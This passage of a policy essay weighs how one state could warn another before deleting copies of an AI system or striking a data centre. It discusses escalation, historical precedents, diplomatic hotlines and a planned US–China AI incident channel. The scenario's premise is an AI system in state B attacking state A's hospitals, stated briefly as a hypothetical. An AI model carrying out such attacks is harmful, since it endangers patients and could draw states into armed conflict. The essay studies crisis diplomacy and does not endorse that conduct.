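The situation in the last row is the dangerous one, because by then both governments are searching each other's networks and each regards its own search as defensive. The steps A needs to take to avoid it are easy, but their order matters. Compensation offered in the first hour might look like an attempt to buy silence. Evidence matters most, because B can check the logs against records that A does not control. A claim to have been protecting hospitals is less useful, since a saboteur would say the same.

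Warning B before the deletion would show it the most respect, but the warning might leak. A can reduce that risk by sending its message just as its operators start work. By then a leak could do little harm, and B would still hear about the operation from A before it heard from the data centre.

### How the missile could escalate

A missile strike gives B much less time to respond. It kills the night shift and cuts off the ambulance dispatchers, and B's commanders have to decide within minutes whether a larger attack has begun. If A says nothing, they may strike A's launchers at once because they fear losing their own aircraft on the ground. A would then be under missile attack from a country it had not meant to fight.

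An immediate statement that there will be no second missile might delay retaliation, but recent experience gives little reason to rely on it. When India struck targets in Pakistan in May 2025, it called its action "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and said it had hit no military facilities. Pakistan still retaliated, and the two countries fought for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire.

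Advance warning has a better record. On 23 June 2025, after the American attack on its nuclear sites, Iran gave notice before firing missiles at the American air base at Al Udeid in Qatar, and nobody died. Trump publicly thanked Iran for the warning, and a ceasefire between Israel and Iran began the next day. Other pressures also favoured a ceasefire, but dead American soldiers would have made it much harder to reach. In the hospital case, an hour's notice would let the data centre's staff leave and the dispatchers switch to paper, but the copies might be gone by then.

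A's logs and compensation might help repair relations with B after some months, but they would come too late to affect how B's air force responded on the night of the action. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia and killed three Chinese citizens. The United States apologised and blamed an outdated map. China called the explanation unconvincing and suspended military contacts, while crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in Chinese cities. The United States eventually agreed to pay $4.5 million to the victims and $28 million for the building, and relations recovered. A could expect a similar recovery at best.

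### Which channels could carry a warning?

A's embassy can deliver a message at night if A knows which official to contact. Since 2024 the UN has also run a global directory of contact points for cyber incidents, which lists diplomatic and technical offices in more than 100 states. States join voluntarily, and a listed office has no legal duty to answer at night.

Some pairs of states have their own hotlines. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange notices about cyber incidents through the centres that already handled their messages about missile launches. The Obama administration reportedly used that link in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. A hotline helps only if states use it. India and Pakistan have long had one between their military operations chiefs, but after India accidentally launched a missile in March 2022, Pakistan complained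 that India had not told it about the launch until after Pakistan announced the incident.

The newest line, between the United States and China, is for AI incidents. The two governments announced it at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House described a channel "for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while China's State Council wrote "AI incidents". Neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline for answering. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the plan discussed before the summit concerned incidents that threaten national security.

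The channel still seemed unfinished in November. Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 10 November that the two countries were creating it so that each could quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. The next round of talks was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working.

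Bessent described a government using the line to report trouble with its own country's AI. A would instead be reporting that a system in B is attacking A's hospitals and that A is about to suspend the copies. The published wording does not rule out such a message, but it includes no commitment by the other side to answer. If B is a third country, the line does not reach it.

The hotline might also have little information to pass on. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Washington could therefore receive a call about an American company's agent before the company had reported anything. China has more power over its companies but divides the supervision of AI among several agencies. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first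 AI crisis*, urge the two governments to talk regularly before they need to. Regular test calls would be an easy start and would show each side which office answers.

Article 51 requires states to report self-defence to the Security Council, but B would have chosen its response long before a report arrived. The American letter about the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites is dated five days after the attack, and the one about the 2026 campaign ten days after it began. Such letters put a legal claim on record and let other governments dispute it. The duty also applies only to self-defence, so it would cover the missile but not a deletion that A justified by necessity. The plea of necessity has no notice requirement of its own, so A could say nothing in the case where a short message would be easiest to send.
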